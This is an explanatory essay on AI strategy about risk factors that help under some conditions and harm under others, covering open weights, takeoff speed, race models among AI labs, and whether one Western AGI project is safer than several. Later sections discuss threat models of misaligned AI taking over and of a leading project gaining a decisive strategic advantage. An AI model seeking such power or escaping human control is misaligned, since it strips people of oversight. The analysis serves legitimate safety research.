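# Risk Factors in AI Development That Help Under Some Conditions and Harm Under Others

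## What does it mean for a risk factor to change sign?

In AI safety, a risk factor is a feature of the world that changes the probability of an AI catastrophe, which usually means a very large failure of AI systems or a loss of human control over them. The most commonly discussed risk factors are whether companies publish their models, how many companies compete, how much computing hardware exists, how fast the technology moves and how closely governments get involved. For most of these, some researchers think that more would make the world safer and others think the reverse. Often one side is wrong, but sometimes both have a point because the factor lowers risk under some conditions and raises it under others.

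The sign of an effect is its direction. It is positive when more of the factor means more risk, and negative when more of it means less. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is the reference for the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, calls something a "risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely and a "security factor" if it makes one less likely. A factor that changes sign would need both names, so a neutral sense of "risk factor" that covers both directions is more useful for this subject.

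### The features in question

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, call it fast if it lasts months, weeks or days and slow if it lasts years or decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of AI development, uses more specific endpoints, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and falls between Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two categories.

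Polarity concerns who ends up with the power that AI confers. In a unipolar outcome one actor holds decisive power, and in a multipolar one several actors hold comparable power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the related term "singleton" for a world with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A world that solved its major coordination problems by treaty could count as a singleton, even if no single company or dictator ruled it.

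A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. A lab can use it to serve customers, to make models more capable or to make them safer, and *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute put to one use is unavailable for the others. This suggests why it isn't obvious whether more compute raises or lowers risk.

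The offense–defense balance is whether a gain in capability helps attackers or defenders more. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines a future in which anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. In that future, each additional independent actor with the technology lowers the chance of escaping disaster. The balance might be quite different in cyberwarfare or drone weaponry, so it probably has no single value for AI as a whole.

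A deciding condition is a second feature whose value determines the sign of the factor under study. Any of these features can play either role, depending on the question. They also influence each other. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to lead to a more multipolar world, since developers would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. So it is risky to reason as if takeoff speed and polarity varied independently.

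### Interaction and reversal

Epidemiologists call this kind of dependence interaction, meaning that the effect of one exposure depends on whether another is present. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from data on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. Asbestos therefore added about half a percentage point for non-smokers and more than three and a half points for smokers.

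But the comparison reverses when the effect is measured as a multiple. Asbestos multiplied a non-smoker's risk by about six and a smoker's by less than five. Smoking therefore makes asbestos more harmful when we compare differences in risk, and less harmful when we compare ratios. VanderWeele and Knol add that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. The statement that two risk factors interact is therefore almost uninformative unless the scale is specified.

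A reversal of direction is a much stronger claim, because an exposure that helps one group and harms another does so whether one compares risks by subtracting or dividing. The tutorial's example is a trial of two breast cancer therapies, only one of which included the drug tamoxifen. Among patients under 50 with low levels of the progesterone receptor, a larger share were free of disease after three years on the therapy without tamoxifen. In all the other groups, the therapy with tamoxifen did better. Epidemiologists call this a qualitative or crossover interaction; "sign flip" is a plainer name for it. A reversal also matters for decisions in a way that a difference in size may not. If a drug helps everyone, some more than others, everyone should get it if there is enough, but people it harms should not get it however much there is.

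As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer can either keep a model's weights private or release them, and the probability of catastrophe depends on this choice and on the speed of takeoff.

| Invented numbers | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay private | 20% | 30% |
| Open release | 16% | 36% |
| Effect of release | −4 points | +6 points |

A possible explanation for these numbers is that a slow takeoff gives outsiders time to find the model's flaws and build defenses, while in a fast one, release mostly puts a dangerous system into more hands before anyone is ready.

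Now suppose that nobody knows whether takeoff will be slow or fast, and the odds are even. Risk averages 25 percent without release (20 percent in a slow takeoff and 30 in a fast one) and 26 percent with it (16 and 36). Release therefore raises risk by one point on average, and someone who had to decide at once might reasonably go by that figure. But a person who saw only the average would think the choice hardly matters, when release lowers risk by four points in a slow takeoff and raises it by six in a fast one. The average change is also sensitive to the odds. It is zero when the chance of a fast takeoff is 40 percent, the break-even probability, and below that release lowers risk on average.

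The sign flip also appears, as it should, when we measure the effect of release as a ratio instead of a difference. Releasing the weights multiplies risk by 0.8 in a slow takeoff and by 1.2 in a fast one. The effect of takeoff speed changes in size but not in sign. A fast takeoff is worse than a slow one by ten points if the weights stay private and by twenty if the developer releases them. A claim of a sign flip therefore has to name the factor whose effect reverses.

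### Effects that resemble a sign flip

The most common confusion is to mistake an effect that varies greatly in size for one that changes sign. For example, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that an extra unit of safety research today does more good if takeoff is fast, because a slow takeoff would bring in many more people, perhaps multiplying all earlier safety work by hundreds. The essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk* goes further, arguing that the job itself changes. In a fast takeoff, the people already worried about catastrophe do most of the alignment research and have to solve the technical problem. In a slow one, industry does much of that research for its own reasons, so the people already worried have to work out what industry will neglect. These large differences should affect what researchers work on, but neither argument implies that safety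 research is harmful in one of the two cases.

We can check a model for sign changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a scenario in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and government caps on each company's risk cut that to about 40 percent. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months changes the direction of only one of the paper's main comparisons. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates, so this is evidence about a model and only indirectly about the world. It still cautions against expecting sign changes everywhere, since takeoff speed can be very important yet reverse few comparisons.

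An effect can also have a fixed sign that nobody knows. In an example from Bostrom's openness paper, sharing code and ideas lets more developers build advanced AI, which increases the variety of systems. But those developers will build on the same code, which makes their systems more alike and more prone to fail in the same way. Bostrom concludes that the net effect on diversity is ambiguous. It may well be that one of these effects is stronger under all realistic conditions and we just haven't measured which.

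Compare this with what the same paper has to offer on openness and the influence of today's governments and elites. If hardware is the bottleneck in building advanced AI, openness strengthens them: once everyone has the algorithms, computing power decides the outcome, and computing power is something that money can buy and governments can partly control. If the bottleneck is a final software insight, openness weakens them, because a small group can add the last idea to a shared stock and win. Here Bostrom has named the condition and explained how it reverses the effect. (The outcome is influence and not catastrophe, but the logic is the same.)

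In both cases, a decision-maker feels unsure whether the factor will help or harm, but different evidence would reduce that uncertainty. When the sign is fixed but unknown, research on the factor itself would help. When the sign flips, two people can agree on every number in a table like the one above and still disagree about policy, because they expect the conditions in different columns. Evidence about takeoff speed might settle their disagreement, but more study of open release would not.

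Some effects reverse with the dose. Everyone needs some vitamin A for eyesight, but too much damages anyone's liver. A delay in AI development might work like this too: the first few months could give safety researchers time they badly need, while a delay of many years could shift development to less careful countries. If so, the problem is to find the right amount. With a true sign flip, the same amount helps in one world and harms in another, and choosing a moderate dose only makes the benefit or harm smaller. The two can occur together. If further delay starts to do harm after three months in one world and after three years in another, then extending a one-year delay would do harm in the first and help in the second.

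### Where the idea entered AI strategy

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommends determining a parameter's "sign", meaning whether more or less of it would be desirable, even when nobody can yet influence it. His own examples show that the sign can depend on other conditions. He judges faster progress in computer hardware to be undesirable on balance, but allows that this could change if other threats to humanity's existence turned out to be extremely large. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei that these other threats may be larger than Bostrom assumes. Amodei argues that we see no evidence of alien civilizations, which suggests that something stops most of them, and that a runaway AI is an unlikely cause because its spread through space would be as visible as its makers' would have been.

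Bostrom's discussion of cognitive enhancement, or making people smarter, gives a clear early example of a risk factor changing sign. Smarter people would speed up technology in general, so humanity would reach its most dangerous moments sooner but with better minds. Bostrom argues that whether this helps depends on the kind of danger. Suppose the threat is a weapon that, once invented, would give any war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The best protection might be a long period beforehand in which nations learn to live in peace. If intelligence does little to speed up that learning, enhancement increases the risk by bringing the weapon sooner. Controlling a superintelligent AI, in his view, calls for foresight and theoretical insight and offers little chance to learn from experience, so enhancement probably helps here.

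The post by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, dated August 12, 2014, probably did not come first. Bostrom thanks both men in his acknowledgments for discussions, and Ord for detailed comments, so the book's argument was circulating among them before publication. The post adds an argument about neuromorphic AI, which imitates parts of the brain's organization without copying any particular brain. Bostrom considered it less safe than other designs because engineers could build it by imitation, without understanding why it works. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that such a system would be hard to understand and control, and bad to have in a fast takeoff. But they argue that if a system is hard to understand, it may also be bad at rapidly redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Since they think a slow takeoff is much safer, they suggest we should "perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches".

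This reversal differs from the kind in the table. A brain-like design could be more dangerous at both takeoff speeds and still lower the total risk by making a slow takeoff more likely. The post doesn't claim that the design is safer once takeoff is slow. In the invented example, if a design added two percentage points of risk in each column of the private-weights row but cut the chance of a fast takeoff from 50 to 20 percent, overall risk would fall from 25 to 24 percent.

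The post gives no evidence that opacity would slow progress, beyond the plausibility of the idea, and this is the weak point of the argument. It looks weaker now than it did in 2014. Developers only partly understand today's leading systems, which are large neural networks, but people who model takeoff still assume that such systems will speed up AI research enormously. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which research becomes 28 times as fast over the takeoff period. That speedup is also an assumption, but few people now seem to expect opacity to slow progress.

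The post ends with a distinction that does not depend on brain-like AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that a technical safety researcher may reasonably work as if takeoff will be fast, because early work matters most in that case. The same assumption is a mistake for someone choosing a strategic direction, since the choice may itself affect how fast takeoff is.

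## Do more developers, or better-informed ones, make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine a common worry about AI, that every extra competitor puts more pressure on the others to skimp on safety. In the model, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but under some conditions they make it safer. Knowing how strong one's rivals are can also increase or reduce the danger, depending on the conditions.

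### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the first AI can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

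A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The figures below use e = 0.5.

Dropping every precaution adds exactly one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest takes them all. If µ is 5, dropping precautions only helps a team against a rival within one point of its own capability.

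Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. How a team balances these two effects depends on what it knows, so the model has three cases that differ in what teams know.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** All teams choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. The expected loss from the cut is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), or teams choose complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the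 AI research of their day, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** Stronger teams are now more careful, because they will probably win anyway. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, and the strongest team always wins. At e = 0.5, a team is completely safe once its capability reaches 1.5 in a race of two teams, or 3 in a race of five.

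**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** The strongest team wins here too, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be its chance of success. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of only 0.4, while a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

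Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might assign gives the probability of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own only | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.097 | 0.22 |

### When a larger field is safer

When teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk at µ = 1 and more than halves it at µ = 5. The two-team and five-team curves cross near µ = 3.8, at a risk of about 5 percent.

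At µ = 1, no team is strong enough to be completely safe, and every team takes more risk against four rivals than against one. The best of five teams is more capable on average than the best of two (0.83 against 0.67), but not by enough to make up for the extra pressure.

At µ = 5, each team is still more likely to be weak enough to cut some corners in a larger race, with a 60 percent chance in a race of five and 30 percent in a race of two. But a careless team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. The chance that both teams in a race of two are weak (below 1.5) is 9 percent, and the chance that all five are weak (below 3) in a race of five is 7.8 percent. The best of five weak teams also tends to be nearer the top of the weak range, so a win by that team leads to disaster one time in six, compared with one in three for the best of two. Multiplying the probabilities for each race gives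 the table's figures of 0.030 for two teams and 0.013 for five.

Whether more teams raise or lower the risk depends on µ only if capabilities are private. If capabilities are public, more teams always raise the risk, because the runner-up is more likely to be close behind the leader. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, more teams either raise the risk or leave it at zero.

The benefit of a larger field also depends on the assumption that losers do no harm. In the five-team race at µ = 5, most of the careless teams lose, so their carelessness has no effect. But a real AI developer in third place can still lose control of a system. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a two-country version of the model, where the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. The larger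 that effect, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and the loser, who is usually weaker, is often less careful.

Some models assume that all labs are equally able, so an unusually strong lab cannot win and make the outcome safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies identical labs that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up endangers everyone but considers only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as more labs join. Each new lab also gives the others one more rival to take business from. Labs spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent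 with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. The 75 percent is again the AI Futures Project's assumption, and the model is used only to calculate how risk changes from that level with the number of labs.

Gan assumes there that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. In an alternative version, each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. Labs then don't necessarily race harder as their number grows past three, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the number of firms can also determine whether more resources for each firm help or harm.

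Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend adding competitors. They would encourage teams to merge, and they think that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, in which the separated teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. That seems right, since the reversal needs private information, a large µ and harmless losers all at once. (The model counts only disasters, and ignores who holds power after the race.)

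### Knowing how strong a rival is

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, complete ignorance of capabilities is never riskier than public or private knowledge, but public knowledge is not always riskier than private knowledge. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own is therefore only partly true. With two teams and e = 0.5, the risk at µ = 0.5 is 0.67 if capabilities are public and 0.78 if they are private. At µ = 4, public knowledge is riskier, at 0.12 compared with 0.047 for private. The two risks are equal at µ = 5/3, where both are 0.27.

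When µ is small, private information leads almost every team to choose low safety. In the two-team race at µ = 0.5, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only one third, because its rival might be just as strong. With public information, a team that has a clear lead knows it and can choose more safety.

When µ is large, a disaster under private information requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that is proportional to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, it requires only that the top two teams be close together, and that probability is proportional to 1/µ. With two teams, a tenfold increase in µ therefore cuts the risk about a hundredfold under private information but only about tenfold under public information. When enmity is at e = 1, private information is never riskier than public information.

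Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise teams to share information about their capabilities if µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to reach any agreement, an effect their model does not include.

The 2013 model also leaves out luck, since the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, which sets how much a lead in score improves the odds of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, at m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and as m approaches infinity their model becomes the 2013 one. In a simulated race with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher.

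This happens because luck most affects rivals who know they are evenly matched. Each has a strong reason to cut safety a little further if a small lead decides the race, but when the outcome depends partly on luck, a small lead helps little and both quickly become more careful. Under private information, the typical gap between winner and loser is wider, so a little more luck hardly changes anyone's behavior at first.

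Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races are less decisive early on or in new fields, when nobody knows what will work, and more decisive near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing work on fission. By 1942, American and British officials had a much better idea of what building a bomb would take, and the work was secret. If a race becomes more decisive as it goes on, openness about capabilities could make it safer at first and more dangerous later, even if the competitors stay the same.

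Other historical cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s the United States overestimated Soviet missile production, believed it was far behind, and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the idea that private information makes those who think they are weak take risks. Human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also behaved less safely when they fell behind. Sputnik is an example of public information about a close rival. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, Washington gave new priority to a delayed satellite program, failed in a test that December and succeeded the next month or so. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

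These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its predictions, and most show how fast a country moved, not which precautions it gave up. The missile case also involves a false belief, and the Americans might have behaved quite differently if they had known nothing about Soviet missiles.

### Knowing what a rival is doing

Teams in these models choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's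 at a smaller rate β.

The question is whether the firms can keep to the pace of safety without a government making them. If both slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), since it loses by its own slowdown but gains by its rival's. If only one slows, it gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a single number for how much danger racing brings. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

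| Effective hazard | Which strategies are stable | If firms can hide their progress for a while |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Pacing fails however short the delay |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Pacing survives only if the delay is short |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Pacing can survive any delay |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced themselves, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, while a leader that keeps racing earns 0.3448. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. Even firms following the pacing strategy keep racing if safety has fallen too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up costs too much.

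The last column of the table comes from a version in which rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before anyone reacts, and it keeps that lead afterward. This is more tempting the longer the delay before rivals find out. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula gives the longest delay under which firms can sustain restraint as 0.09 (arbitrary) time units at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. In this version, then, firms can sustain restraint under much more secrecy when racing is more dangerous.

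So hidden capabilities can make the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they either make restraint harder or don't affect whether it is possible. The main reason is that different things are hidden in the two models. In the 2013 model, each team's capability is set by chance and no team can respond to a rival's move, so a team can learn only how close the contest is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level and know it, but secrecy can hide a rival's decision to speed up. If firms can see that decision, they can respond to it, which makes speeding up less attractive in the first place. These firms also can't gain speed by dropping precautions, because safety advances at the same rate whatever they do. A close contest therefore doesn't tempt them to cut corners as it does in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose countries choose only once,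 like the teams in the 2013 model, expect information to play a different role where agreements are possible.

Real transparency would probably reveal both a company's pace and its rank. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside AI companies, such as those from the independent organization METR, could shorten the delay. Reporting that a company has kept to an agreed pace supports restraint, but revealing that it is two weeks behind the leader may prompt companies to speed up. Reporting each company's pace but not its rank might avoid this problem while still supporting restraint, though neither model includes such an arrangement.

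Gan considers a more radical case, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. Rivals then learn how to make each advance, whereas monitoring would show them only that someone had made it. No lab can get ahead, and each takes into account all the danger its research adds. The labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. Any delay in publishing, or any research kept private, brings back part of the race.

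### Slow news and low trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms advance at the same speed until they stop permanently, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

Now suppose the news arrives after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough (more than 15 time units in the paper's example), racing forever becomes self-enforcing. Firms that race forever are certain to end in disaster, although better outcomes remain possible. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, and if the delays are short enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly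 proportional to the average delay.

This assumes that stopping development ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch the case of a technology that remains dangerous after development halts. In that case, the additional danger from going further is what restrains a firm. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology then prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect. The same change shortens the race if stopping ends the danger.

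Up to this point, transparency about what rivals are doing has only helped, but it can also hurt when a firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop. The firms can then end the race either by both stopping at a known date, without waiting for proof, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster news makes it safer to stop first. But it also means a firm loses less by ignoring the date and racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

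In the paper's numerical example, the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 to 1, or about 8 percent. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average, stopping together at once and racing forever are both possible outcomes. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, going first becomes worthwhile and disaster is no longer certain. A moderate improvement in transparency can therefore remove the only safe outcome, while a larger one can make safety possible again.

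With the other numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's example held fixed, transparency backfires in this way only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance that its rival is rational. They call this level of trust intermediate, but it is very low in ordinary terms. At higher levels of trust, faster news never makes disaster certain.

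## Is it safer for one project to lead or for several to stay level?

A lead in an AI race could give the winner far more power in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. A lead of a few months might only gain the winner some market share if takeoff is slow, but if it is fast, the same lead might bring what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to take over the world. It would then matter a great deal whether the winner's AI is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intend, and whether anyone is close enough behind to stop it.

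### How months become a decisive lead

Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. The leader is about 41 percent more capable (a factor of √2) if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable (2⁶) if it doubles every month.

A small lead can also become a large one. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its rival, and each project's capability doubles yearly until it automates AI research and monthly after that. By the time the rival automates its research, the leader has doubled its capability six times and is 64 times as capable as the rival. The ratio stays at 64 for as long as both projects keep doubling every month.

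Effective compute is a measure of AI progress that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organization Forethought, estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a project six months ahead would have about three times its rival's effective compute. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in four months. In that case, at tenfold a year, a project four months ahead would have a thousand times its rival's effective compute.

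*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI or many will hold power, argues that a lead becomes decisive only if capability doubles in much less time than the length of the lead. It argues that this is unlikely in a close race because training a new model takes three to six months, so a leader who is six months ahead may get through only one or two rounds of self-improvement before the rival starts. The leader also has to turn capability into power before others catch up. Hacking into rivals' computers might be quick enough, but gaining political influence or buying up the supply of chips would probably take too long. A leader that could beat any one rival might also lose to several acting together. The essay acknowledges that its argument is weaker if an AI can learn without full retraining, since it could then improve much faster.

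Growth may also stop early. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain. With monthly doubling, the leader in the example above would reach that point after ten months and its rival after sixteen, so the 64-fold lead would start to shrink in the tenth month and be gone by the sixteenth. The leader may or may not have time to do something irreversible before then.

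The source of the growth matters as well as its speed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect power to be most concentrated if AI improves mainly through software, because whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms can go ahead without anyone's help. If progress depends on better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. If it depends on building more factories, mines and power plants, many more countries gain influence. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent from software alone, 75 percent from software and chip technology together, and 90 percent when chip production is included. They call these estimates, which exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war, very rough.

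### A single Western project

Governments could also create a leader on purpose. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, asks what would happen if the United States merged its leading AI projects or shut down all but one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

Merging the American companies into one project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit could be modest, because regulation might restrain the companies anyway. Competition also has safety benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

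Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. A country with a long lead can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous, so pooling American chips to go faster now might allow more caution later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and a merger would bring its AGI six months closer. The American lead would grow to 15 months if China responded by speeding up by three months, but shrink to nine if China sped up by nine. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project down. Even a longer lead might not result in more caution, because a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

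Information security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but would also be a more tempting target. In the comments on the version posted to the LessWrong forum, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one reader imagines a thief with a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's weights. If the chance against each of three separate projects were 33 percent, the thief would succeed at least once 70 percent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that one theft is as bad as another. In reply to a similar objection, Hadshar says that security only has to be good enough, and expects that the government could protect two to five projects very well. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive.

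They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No outside company would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, and they point out that there is only one president. The law could require the project to share access and submit to oversight, but its leaders might ignore such rules once they had enough power. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, and that pressure is harder to remove than a legal requirement.

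Hadshar and Davidson mention one case in which this effect reverses. Without a merger, American companies might get so far ahead that the United States dominates the world. If a merger slowed them enough for China to keep up, power would be less concentrated globally. They give this case little weight because several conditions would have to hold at once.

Their best guess is that centralizing would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and argue more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They also think that how well one project is run, or how well several are regulated, matters more than the number of projects.

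### The objection from AI takeover

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and say they haven't modeled how their conclusion depends on that estimate. One reader objected that the conclusion depends on it entirely. The reader argued that if AI takes power from everyone, it hardly matters how evenly people shared it before, and that if AI advances very quickly from human level to far beyond it, only the quality of the first project matters. The reader would prefer control by almost any human group to a permanent loss of human control.

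Hadshar replied that their estimate is lower than many people's but higher than many others', and that even a much higher estimate wouldn't settle the matter. A merger could intensify the race with China, making an AI takeover more likely, while regulation might keep the race between American companies under control. Hadshar also doubts that a human dictatorship would always be better than an AI one, and thinks some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

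The reply shows that a high risk of AI takeover doesn't automatically favor one project. It is a weaker defense of the original verdict, which rested on the risk of people abusing power. As an invented example, suppose that if AI doesn't take over, the chance that a person or group seizes power is 5 percent with several projects and 10 percent with one. Suppose also that a merger cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of an AI takeover is 10 percent with several projects, a merger raises total risk from 14.5 to 17.2 percent. If it is 40 percent, a merger lowers total risk from 43 to 38.8 percent. Total risk is the same either way when the chance of an AI takeover with several projects is about 22 percent.

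So two people who agree about the risk of dictatorship can disagree about a merger because they disagree about how hard alignment is. But Hadshar, in reply, rejects the assumption that a merger reduces takeover risk. If a merger leaves that risk unchanged or raises it, several projects are safer however likely takeover is, unless it is certain. The race with China may therefore be the more important thing to study.

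### One bad AI or one good one

In the LessWrong discussion, the strongest argument for fewer projects comes from a reader who compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned AIs. Every additional project is another draw, even if the projects don't race. The reader thinks a single misaligned AI could be catastrophic because attack is easier than defense. People die easily, capable terrorists often succeed, and an aligned AI built three months earlier might not protect anyone. On this view, the world should build AGIs as rarely as possible, and use any aligned one it gets to improve the odds before building another.

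Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest. It could find a method of alignment and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. If it took safety seriously and still succeeded commercially, its competitors would have no excuse for not doing the same. The urn argument and Davidson's answer lead to opposite conclusions from the same odds. If each project independently has a 40 percent chance of building an aligned AI, a single project succeeds 40 percent of the time. With five projects, at least one succeeds 92 percent of the time, but all five succeed only 1 percent of the time. Whether more projects raise or lower the risk therefore depends on whether one good AI is enough to protect everyone or one bad AI is enough to ruin everything.

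Real projects are not independent. If similar methods make them fail together, adding more of them would do less good and less harm than calculated here. The offense–defense balance may also shift over time. Davidson thinks one good project can save the rest at the capability levels of the next few years, but this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

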